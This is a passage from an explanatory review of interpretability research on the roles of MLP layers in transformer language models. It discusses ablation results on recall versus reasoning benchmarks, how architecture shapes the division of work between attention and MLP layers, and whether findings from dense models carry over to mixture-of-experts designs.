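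Jaiswal and colleagues also claim that the fixed MLP layers mainly serve recall. When they halved the layers' output in a 1-billion-parameter model, scores fell by 70% on LAMBADA and 39% on ARC-Easy, which they class as recall tasks. Scores fell by only 4% on Winogrande and 3% on PIQA, which they class as reasoning tasks. Some of this contrast comes from the choice of tests. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, which depends heavily on the context. Winogrande has two options per question, and the intact model scored only 52%, barely above chance, so its score had little room to fall. PIQA is better evidence because it also has two options per question, but the intact model scored 70% and still scored 68% with the output halved.

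### Roles that depend on the rest of the model

An MLP layer can't move information between positions, so when Smithline and Mascioli removed attention from their modular addition models, accuracy fell to the chance level of 1 in 113 in every design. Within architectural limits like this one, a role found in one trained model may reflect how training divided the work in that model, rather than a property of MLP layers. For example, carrying a digit moved partly to attention when each token had fewer neurons available, and recognising a phrase may have moved to a table when the model had one.

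A role can therefore recur in many models even if a different design could have divided the work differently. The experiments with frozen layers and synthetic tasks suggest that standard training tends to put general associations in MLP layers and the use of context in attention, so models with similar designs and training would develop similar roles.

This matters when applying older findings to newer models. Cheng and colleagues describe mixture-of-experts as the standard design for frontier models, but most experiments on individual neurons used dense models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The roles may still carry over. Smithline and Mascioli do not claim that their figures apply to large language models, and the shift to attention mostly disappeared when each token could use two experts instead of one. The large models that Cheng and colleagues trained use six selected experts and two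 permanent ones for every token, so any similar shift could be small.
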